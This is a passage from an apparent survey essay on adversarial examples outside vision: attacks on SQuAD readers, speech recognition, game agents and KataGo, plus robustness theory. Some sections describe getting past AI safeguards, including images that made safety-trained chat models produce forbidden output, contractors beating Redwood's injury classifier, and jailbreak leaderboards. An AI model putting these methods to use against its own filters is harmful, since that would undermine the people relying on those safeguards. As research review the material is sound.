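Jia and Liang generated such sentences by rule. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their software changed the meaning by replacing "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign". It then took a fake answer of the right grammatical type, "Central Park", from a fixed list and combined it with the altered question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five paid workers each corrected the grammar, and three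 others removed versions that were still ungrammatical or contradicted the right answer. The attack tried every remaining version on the program and kept the one that led to the worst answer.

This reduced the average score of the sixteen programs from 75.4 to 36.4, and none scored above 46.6. On four of the programs, Jia and Liang also tried other additions:

| Addition to the passage | Average score of four programs |
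|---|---|
| None | 75.7 |
| One approved sentence, picked at random | 43.4 |
| The approved sentence that did the most harm | 31.3 |
| Ten common words in a meaningless string, found by search | 46.1 |
| The same, but the search could also use words from the question | 6.7 |

Jia and Liang then gave the altered passages to people. With a randomly picked added sentence, the human score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. With the most harmful sentence it fell to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from the scoring, which counts only the worst of up to five attempts at each question. People who answer a question five times will sometimes slip anyway. When people answered wrongly, they chose words from the added sentence 27.3 percent of the time, compared with 96.6 percent for the programs. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one program and found only one that a reader could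 take as an answer to the question.

### Matching words instead of reading

The programs may have been looking for the sentence most like the question. One program withstood the added sentences more often when the question repeated a phrase from the passage. The question shared four consecutive words with the passage in 41.5 percent of the program's successes and 21.0 percent of its failures. It also did better on short questions, where changing a single word leaves little resemblance between the question and the added sentence.

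That rule works well on SQuAD. Wang and Bansal (2018) pointed out in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* that most answers sit in sentences worded like the question, so training rarely penalises a program for matching words. Matching words is a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, and the passage about Jeff Dean exposes it much as their image of a cat with an elephant's skin exposed the reliance on texture.

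Image classifiers are too sensitive to changes that don't matter. Jia and Liang thought the reading programs had the opposite weakness of being too stable, because they treated a sentence about a different man in a different game as if it meant the same thing.

The sentences chosen to fool one program also transferred to the others, reducing their scores to between 32 and 40. The meaningless strings transferred less well, leaving programs of a different design with scores of 49 to 61. This resembles the split between features and bugs in the image experiments. Different programs all match words because doing so helps on ordinary questions, while a string tuned to one program probably also exploits that program's quirks.

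### Training on the added sentences

Jia and Liang retrained one model on passages with added sentences, and its score under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. The score fell to 39.2, only slightly above the 34.3 scored by a model without the extra training. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the original fake answers.

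Wang and Bansal fixed much of this by putting the sentences in random positions and drawing the fake answers from a far larger set. They tested a stronger program:

| Training data | Ordinary passages | Sentence at the end | Sentence at the start | At the start, with new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| Plus sentences always at the end | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
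| Plus varied sentences in random positions | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

*Power in Numbers* (2024) reports something similar for a small language model, ELECTRA-Small. Training with one added sentence per passage generalised poorly, while training with four or five worked on every test but one. These results favour the narrow interpretation, since more varied data removed most of the defect with little loss of ordinary accuracy. But they don't show that the programs had learned to read, because the tests used sentences of the same general kind as the training data.

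Larger models eventually handled the old attacks without special training. According to *DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of human-written adversarial items based on SQuAD fooled GPT-3.5 in 10.5 percent of cases and never fooled GPT-4. Those items were years old, though, and GPT-4 did worse on newer material. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4's score fell from 91.1 to 77.0 when the researchers added four plausible but irrelevant paragraphs.

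Models trained to reason at length before answering have the problem too. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models on eleven sets of tasks, adding text screened to make sure it gave no help. An unrelated document reduced the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 77.8 to 70.8, and text written to resemble the question reduced it to 48.0. On questions that require combining several documents, the score fell from 84.0 to 33.0, but on competition mathematics only from 87.7 to 83.2.

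Training mattered here as well. Ordinary training on noisy examples lowered a small model's average score with the misleading text from 24.6 to 16.7, while rewarding the model for picking out the useful information, as well as for right answers, raised it to 33.4. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Most of the open-weight models it covers stayed accurate on short logic problems with 32 irrelevant rules added, but neither size nor training in reasoning reliably predicted which models would stay accurate with more.

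### What counts as a small change to a sentence

Jia and Liang added sentences because it is hard to make a small change to text. Words have no equivalent of raising a pixel value by one step, so an attacker has to try swapping whole words. Readers can see every swap, and a single one can change the right answer. Unlike with images, a perturbation budget can't establish that the right answer is unchanged, so somebody has to judge whether the text still means the same thing.

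That judgement greatly affects the results. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two leading attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. The new sentences often meant something else, and 38 percent of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the attacks' limits to match human judgements of meaning, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that people tended to disagree that the new words kept the meaning, whichever attack had chosen them. Many of the apparent errors in this line of work were therefore reasonable answers, because the attacks had changed what the text meant.

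Some text attacks come close to the altered panda. In one case, misspelling "unrelated" as "uernlated", which a reader would barely notice, made GPT-4 wrongly judge whether one statement followed from another. Jia and Liang's meaningless strings are also fairly close, since a search found them and they have no bearing on the answer. But the added sentences, which are the best-supported result, are a different failure from the altered panda. They meet the broad definition of an adversarial example and show that unintended rules are common outside vision. They don't show that language models have the same extreme sensitivity to tiny changes, and on the evidence from text alone, that sensitivity could still have been peculiar to pixels.

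### Hidden phrases in speech

Sound is continuous, as pictures are. A second of recorded speech is typically 16,000 numbers, and an attacker can change each of them slightly. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a network that transcribes speech. Given a recording $x$ and a phrase $t$ of their choice, they looked for a quiet sound $\delta$ to add:

$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

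The loss $\ell$ is low when the network assigns a high probability to the transcription $t$, and $c$ sets the weight of the loss relative to keeping $\delta$ small. $\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)$ is the peak loudness of the added sound relative to the recording, in decibels. Whenever the search succeeded, Carlini and Wagner lowered the limit $\tau$ and continued until they could find no quieter solution.

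They took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong phrases at random for each. The attack made the network transcribe the exact wrong phrase every time. The added sound averaged $-31$ decibels, which means its peak was about one thirty-fifth of the recording's. They could also make the network transcribe classical music as speech. Making it transcribe nothing was easiest and took added sound below $-45$ decibels.

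One step of the fast gradient sign method could make a transcription wrong but couldn't produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first and then levelled off, so producing a chosen phrase took many small steps. This is further evidence against the strict linear explanation of adversarial examples.

The attack required full knowledge of the network, and the altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. Carlini and Wagner called the added sound nearly inaudible, but *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reported that people could easily notice it in existing attacks of this type. Qin and colleagues hid the changes beneath louder sounds, and a listening study confirmed that the changes were effectively imperceptible. Their attack still succeeded every time. They also made versions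 that kept working under simulated room conditions.

Speech recognition provides the clearest case outside vision of adversarial examples like those found in images. An attacker uses the network's gradient to find a change to the audio that people don't notice but that makes the network produce whatever output the attacker chose. Unlike an image classifier, the speech recognizer DeepSpeech processes sound in sequence and carries information forward from one moment to the next, so an explanation that depends on pixels, or on the filters that process them, can't account for these attacks. Someone who thinks adversarial examples show only a narrow perception defect could still argue that the defect requires continuous inputs and that text is safe.

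### One chat model, two kinds of input

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested something close to that idea on chat models, including one trained to avoid abusive or harmful replies. Automated text attacks mostly failed against this model. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers tested the attacks on an older model, using cases where they knew from exhaustive search that a working input existed. The better of the two attacks found one in only 11 percent of cases, so its failure against the safety-trained model was poor evidence of robustness.

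Carlini and colleagues then attacked chat models that accept pictures as well as text. Altered pictures made each of these models produce the forbidden output in every trial. The researchers conjectured that better text attacks would eventually give an attacker the same control.

The comparison suggests that text had looked safer largely because attacks are harder to find in text. The test is imperfect because the pictures reach the language model through an image-processing network, which may be the source of the weakness. But the language model did produce the harmful text despite its training.

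Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, wrote that human attackers still found worse failures in language models than automated methods did. People can search for attacks in ways that software can't, so a defense for text has to withstand whatever they write.

### A filter meant never to fail

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to build such a defense in a project that Paul Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a language model that continued fan-fiction stories one sentence at a time. A classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was physically harmed. Injury stood in for a catastrophe that an advanced system must never cause. Attackers could write any story they wanted.

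The team began with 166,210 labelled story excerpts and then ran three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first, contractors wrote excerpts that the classifier failed to flag. In the second, GPT-3 generated paraphrases of those excerpts. In the third, contractors used software that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The three rounds added nearly 19,000 excerpts to the training data.

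| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary story excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The filter missed few injuries in ordinary excerpts because its threshold was very cautious, and adversarial training didn't reduce those misses further. It rejected anything that the classifier scored above about 0.2 percent for injury, which threw out roughly a quarter of harmless excerpts. This did little harm to the stories because the language model could try again, and readers liked the filtered continuations almost exactly as much as the unfiltered ones.

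Doubling the attack time is a real gain, but the team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. In an interview with Filan that August, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive. One researcher had needed about 40 minutes with the software to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 percent.

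The team also found that the classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary cut-off of 50 percent, it let through more than 99 percent of the held-out examples written with the software, although most of them described injuries. The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from recognising the style of the contractors' attacks, much as had happened with Jia and Liang's retrained program. They blamed several of their own choices, including a small model and too few rounds of retraining, and didn't think they had shown that adversarial training can't work.

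The project's researchers also came to think they had chosen the wrong kind of failure to study. A classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the story, and a larger model would miss fewer injuries. Under Christiano's distinction, these failures are benign. The project is good evidence that robustness is hard in text, but it provides little evidence about whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal.

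### Chat models since 2023

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets an answer anyway. Jailbreaks have no perturbation budget because, as Rando and colleagues explain, a chat model should never give certain answers to any input. Someone also has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and researchers often use another language model for this, which can be wrong or open to attack. Measured success rates are therefore much less exact than robust accuracy on pictures.

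The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it had examined. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to find one had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months for some models. General ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models ($R^2 = 0.097$), and Davies credited the gains to engineering work on safeguards.

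By July 2026 the best safeguards were considerably stronger. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers ran, and no general jailbreak was found for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. Attacks succeeded against both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across the four. Tests of earlier language-model defenses had shown that a defense that withstands a fixed set of attacks can still fail against a better one.

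The defect was not confined to vision. Attacks on speech recognition are the most direct evidence of this, and attacks on game-playing agents also support it. Language models also rely on unintended rules just as widely, though many of the early word-swapping results exaggerated how fragile they were. The narrow reading has more support on whether the defect can be fixed, since training on varied data defeated the added sentences and work on safeguards made jailbreaks much harder. But both fixes required researchers to target the specific weakness, and the low correlation Davies found is some evidence against expecting more capable models to become robust on their own.

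## Game-playing agents beaten by weaker opponents

A game-playing program chooses actions instead of labels, and its score measures how much harm a bad choice does. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked such programs by changing the pixels they received.

### Editing the screen

Huang and colleagues trained networks on four Atari games using three reinforcement learning algorithms, which teach a network by trial and error to earn a reward. Each network, called a policy, received the last four frames of the game, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and gave a weight to every possible action. The researchers treated the policy's preferred action as the right answer, because game frames don't come with correct moves the way training photographs come with labels. They then used the fast gradient sign method to push the network away from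 that action.

Changing each pixel value by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the agent's score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image file can't record a change that small. The attacks also transferred to policies trained from different random starting weights and, less strongly, to policies trained with a different algorithm.

Although these agents act, their failures can still count as failures of perception. When the attacker was allowed to change a few pixels by a large amount, the attack added a false ball below the real one in Pong. Moving the paddle towards the false ball was good play given the image the agent received. The attacker also edited the agent's input directly, which no opponent inside the game could do. On this evidence, a better image network might have solved the problem.

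### An opponent that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker that cannot edit the victim's input directly. The attacker controls one player in a two-player game and can affect the other player, the victim, only by moving. The victims are simulated robots. Instead of images, each receives the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. In one game a runner tries to get past a blocker, in another a kicker faces a goalkeeper, and in a third two sumo wrestlers try to stay standing.

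The victims came from earlier research. They had learned by self-play, meaning practice against versions of their opponent that were learning alongside them, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues then froze each victim. A frozen victim is simply part of the adversary's surroundings:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

In this equation, $s$ is the state of the game, $a_\alpha$ is the adversary's action, and $a_\nu$ is the victim's action, drawn from its fixed policy $\pi_\nu$. $T$ gives the next state. The two-player game can then be treated as a one-player problem, $T_\alpha$, to which ordinary reinforcement learning can be applied. The researchers trained the adversary with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm, and rewarded it only for winning. The adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less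 than 3 percent of the victim's training, without access to the victim's weights.

The adversarial blocker beat the runner in 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up but collapsed into a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without being touched. In sumo a fallen player loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two victims.

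To find out how a blocker lying in a heap on the ground could win, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical one.

| | Blocker's wins when the runner observes it | Blocker's wins when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

The runner almost always won when it could not see the adversary, even though it did worse when it could not see an ordinary opponent. The adversary must therefore have been winning through what the runner observed.

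The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the activity against a normal opponent. Under this model, activity against the adversary was even less likely than activity against an opponent moving at random. But unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the losses, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of the running and sumo games. The adversary's training had found particular unfamiliar poses that made the victims lose.

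The attack was much less effective in sumo between four-legged robots, where the adversary controls 15 of the numbers the victim observes, compared with 24 in the two-legged version. This fits the idea that vulnerability grows with the number of inputs an attacker can change, though four-legged robots are also harder to topple.

Retraining the runner against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first. This time it interfered physically, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

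### Teaching a network to beat KataGo

The simulated robots were not very good at their games, so perhaps only poor players have these weaknesses. The lecture slides *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2023) named two hopes that a better player could test. Adversarial examples might disappear once a system is far better than any human, or they might be errors of quick judgement that looking ahead would correct. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is both superhuman and able to look ahead.

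In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search program uses both outputs to explore possible continuations, and the positions it examines for each move are counted as visits. The network plays like a weak professional without search, but KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits per move.

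Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a small, randomly initialized network by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The network learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When looking ahead, it used ordinary search for its own turns and sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's network, so the search was tailored to KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

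An adversary that starts as a random network loses almost every game to KataGo, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo first, and moved to a later version whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games. They then increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited the end of the game. Under the rules in use, the game ends when both players pass, and a computer counts the board as it stands. The adversary left scattered stones in KataGo's territory, which a human opponent would have agreed to remove. Playing without search, KataGo passed too early and lost 99.9 percent of games. Some people blamed the rules, but KataGo had trained under them. The researchers then added a hand-written rule against early passing, and the adversary lost every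 game after that.

They repeated the training against this patched version and got an adversary with a different strategy. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and less than 2 percent as many games.

### The ring

The new adversary begins with poor moves and builds a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures all of it at once. In one game the researchers analysed, enclosing the ring took more than 100 moves, and until move 189 KataGo could have saved it with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

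David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it misjudge groups that loop round and connect to themselves, which are very rare in normal games. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of nearly identical positions. Changing the colour of one stone broke the ring but did not affect who was winning or the best move. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

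Search reduced the adversary's success but didn't prevent it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. One reason is that the search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network misjudges rings. The adversary also learned to set deeper traps. After it trained against more search, the capture in the games it won came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, up from 6.4. Looking ahead helps, but the second hope on Gleave's list was too optimistic.

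The adversary loses to novices, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It then played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its ring strategy without help from a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, and also won after giving it nine free stones. Shin Jinseo, South Korea's top player and one of the best in the world, relied on playing well rather than on the ring strategy, and needed a two-stone start, worth about 17 points, to compete with KataGo in a July 2026 match. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, described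 a crushing loss in the first game and a narrow win in the second. Shin went on to win the series, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players have used the strategy against these programs and several others. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people can now beat the best programs by playing like a fool, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. Ke also claimed that knowing the trick in 2017 would have guaranteed a win, but this is a guess, because the published tests did not use AlphaGo. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reported the remarks, compared the trick to adversarial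 examples in image recognition.

### Why strength did not protect it

KataGo became strong by playing itself. Its opponent had the same blind spots, so it rarely lost a game by misjudging rings of stones, and training did little to correct the error. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training ends well before reaching one. It removes the weaknesses that similar players happen to expose and may leave others that only an unusual opponent would look for.

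Ratings have the same limitation because they measure results against a pool of existing players. Exploitability measures how much a player loses to the best possible opponent, and training an adversary gives a lower bound on it. The two measures can differ widely. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents for the card game *Legends of Code and Magic*. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against opponents trained to exploit them. The experiment used only one training run per agent, so the exact gap is uncertain.

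*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) argued that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go. The attacker can only make legal moves, and the game is adversarial by nature. Resisting attack shouldn't make ordinary play worse, as it often seems to do to ordinary accuracy with images. The rules also decide who won, so no one has to judge whether an altered input still has the same correct answer.

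The Go results are therefore good evidence for the misalignment reading's prediction that any strong enough search will find such errors. The adversary was trained with a reward for winning and was not told to look for rings, yet it found a mistake that years of use by professionals and enthusiasts had not revealed. But KataGo's failure is benign by Christiano's distinction, because the program misjudged the board while still playing to win, and nothing about the attack suggests that it had acquired another goal.

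### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers made the first attempt at a fix. In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's practice games from positions with a ring under attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Wu also spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same ring with more or fewer empty points beside it. By May 2023 the new network was beating the original adversary in 94.1 percent of games even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the patched networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits by attacking rings slightly differently.

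Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with later networks. Against the version of December 2023, a new adversary won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits, and *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, gives 27 percent at 65,536. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but the researchers beat the next version as well. They also found a "gift" attack that didn't use rings. In it, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from taking one back. KataGo made this mistake even though its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The gift attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but did much worse against deeper search.

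The researchers' own defense ran for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. It still lost to the last adversary, which had used about a quarter as much computing power, and to a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. The separate adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, so the defense did make attacks harder.

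For their third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks, with their small filters, learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still had the same weakness, even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

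All three defended programs lost many games to newly trained ring attacks, even with 65,536 visits per move:

| Defense | Wins for the new attack |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, network of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

*ResTNet* (2024), which alternates convolutional and transformer layers, greatly reduced the cyclic adversary's success rate from an average of 70.44 percent. However, that attack already existed, and the other defenses also did well against existing attacks but failed against new ones.

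With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play the most likely explanation and suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods of this kind on another two-player task. It found that they generally produced policies that were harder to exploit than those from single-player training, but a newly trained opponent eventually beat every one of them more than half the time.

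Repairing a known weakness takes relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find ways to generate them with less computing power.

### A missing concept or a general weakness?

People who play Go understand that a ring of stones can die like any other group. If KataGo merely lacks this idea, its defeats show a gap in one program's knowledge of one game and are weak evidence about learned systems in general. A reader discussing the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it might have so many errors that a new adversary can always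 find another.

Much of the evidence is consistent with a specific gap in KataGo's ability. Most of the attacks that work reliably involve rings of stones. Attacks without rings become less effective as KataGo searches further, and the early-passing attack stopped working at 32 visits. When Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on positions with and without a ring, they found the clearest differences in a few channels of one layer. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggested attacking strong systems in other games.

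But a missing concept doesn't explain why the concept has been so hard to teach. KataGo trained on ring positions for well over a year, and rings appeared in a large share of the nine-round version's games. Each learned to handle the rings it had trained on, then lost to rings of a different size or with different stones inside. People barely notice these differences and find all the rings about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks still don't represent a feature that amateurs learn easily.

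The misalignment reading also doesn't depend on KataGo having many weaknesses. An adversary won nearly every game by exploiting just one, which didn't show in KataGo's rating or its own confidence. Gleave concluded from this that even very capable systems behave unexpectedly when something optimizes hard against them. The results with robots and the card game give that claim some support outside Go, though those agents were far less capable than KataGo. Gleave left open whether a superintelligent system would share the weakness, and was more concerned about the systems that come just before one, including any that people use to check the behaviour of other systems.

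## Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the forecasts for data and scale

Progress is easier to measure for image classifiers than for Go programs, where the attacks changed with every defense. Since 2017 researchers have attacked CIFAR-10 networks with the same limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value, so their results show how much extra data and larger networks have helped. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 now exceeds 99 percent, while the best robust accuracy is about 75 percent.

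### Why better models might have been safer

Some theoretical work gave grounds for hoping that this gap would close as models improved. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first released as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) replaced photographs with a task they could analyse exactly. The model must classify points in 500 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The researchers trained a network on 50 million random points, tested it on 20 million more and found no errors. They then searched for errors by using projected gradient descent to move points along their own sphere, which kept the correct answer the same. From a typical point on the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was only 0.18 away. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest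 two were 1.25 apart.

They proved that any model with a given error rate must have errors nearby. Let $a$ be the share of the inner sphere that the model classifies correctly, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\text{dist}(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Then

$$\text{dist}(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, if a model is wrong on 1 percent of points, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10, however the errors are arranged. Doubling that limit requires an error rate of about one in 600,000. The distances are this small because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Even if the errors are packed as tightly as possible around one pole, a patch covering 1 percent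 of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, so it is close to almost every other point.

Networks of three different designs came close to this limit. On the spheres, a model can therefore become much harder to attack only by making fewer errors, and improving its accuracy also makes it more robust. If the same were true of photographs, ordinary progress in accuracy would eventually solve the problem.

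Gilmer and colleagues doubted that photographs work that way. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of MNIST's handwritten digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real network that misclassified 0.7 percent of digits had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The network was far easier to fool than its accuracy required. Adversarial training had already made such networks more robust without making them more accurate.

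Another experiment on the spheres gave less reason to rely on accuracy. The researchers built a simple network that classifies every point correctly if each of 500 coefficients falls within a certain range. With unlimited training data, it learned such a solution and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it got 325 of the coefficients wrong, although its estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. When the researchers started it at a perfect solution and trained it further to reduce its average loss on the million points, the loss fell but adversarial examples appeared.

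### How much data robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, argued that the training sets might be too small. They had adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost every training picture correctly under attack, but its accuracy on test pictures under attack was only 47 percent. Image networks seldom overfit this badly in ordinary training.

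To explain the difference, they studied two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class. In an invented example, each input has 3,072 numbers, and each number is a signal of size 1, positive or negative depending on the class, plus noise of size 4. A learner uses a single labelled example as its weights. The weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 3,072 numbers. The score for the right class averages about 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 940, so the learner is right more than 99 percent of the time.

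An attacker doesn't let the noise cancel. The weights have an average size of about 3.3, so moving every number by 0.3 in the harmful direction shifts the score by about

$$3072 \times 0.3 \times 3.3 \approx 3{,}040$$

which wipes out a typical score. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise in its weights shrinks by a factor of ten, and the attacker has to move every number by about 1 to do the same damage. The extra examples hardly matter for ordinary accuracy, but they remove the random weights that the attacker was exploiting.

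In general, Schmidt and colleagues found that one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy in this setting, while the number $n$ needed for robust accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. For a fixed budget, the requirement grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. The lower limit applies to every possible learning algorithm, so no cleverness in training gets round it. It does depend on the data, though. For inputs that are almost entirely black or white, like MNIST digits, rounding each pixel to black or white removes the extra cost. Schmidt and colleagues predicted that existing methods might be stuck on CIFAR-10 until somebody supplied more pictures.

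A later theorem concerned the size of the network. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks that fit their training labels so closely that they memorise some of the random errors in them. If such a network has $p$ parameters, then roughly

$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

$\text{Lip}(f)$ is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, so a small value means a smooth function. A network can memorise $n$ labels with about $n$ parameters, but it needs about $nd$ to do so smoothly, where $d$ is the number of input values per example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is roughly 154 million. The real number is probably lower, because real pictures vary in fewer directions than they have pixels. The theorem offered an attractive explanation for the finding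 by Mądry and colleagues that small networks do badly in adversarial training. But it sets only a minimum size, and a network that meets it may still not be smooth.

### The record from 2017 to 2026

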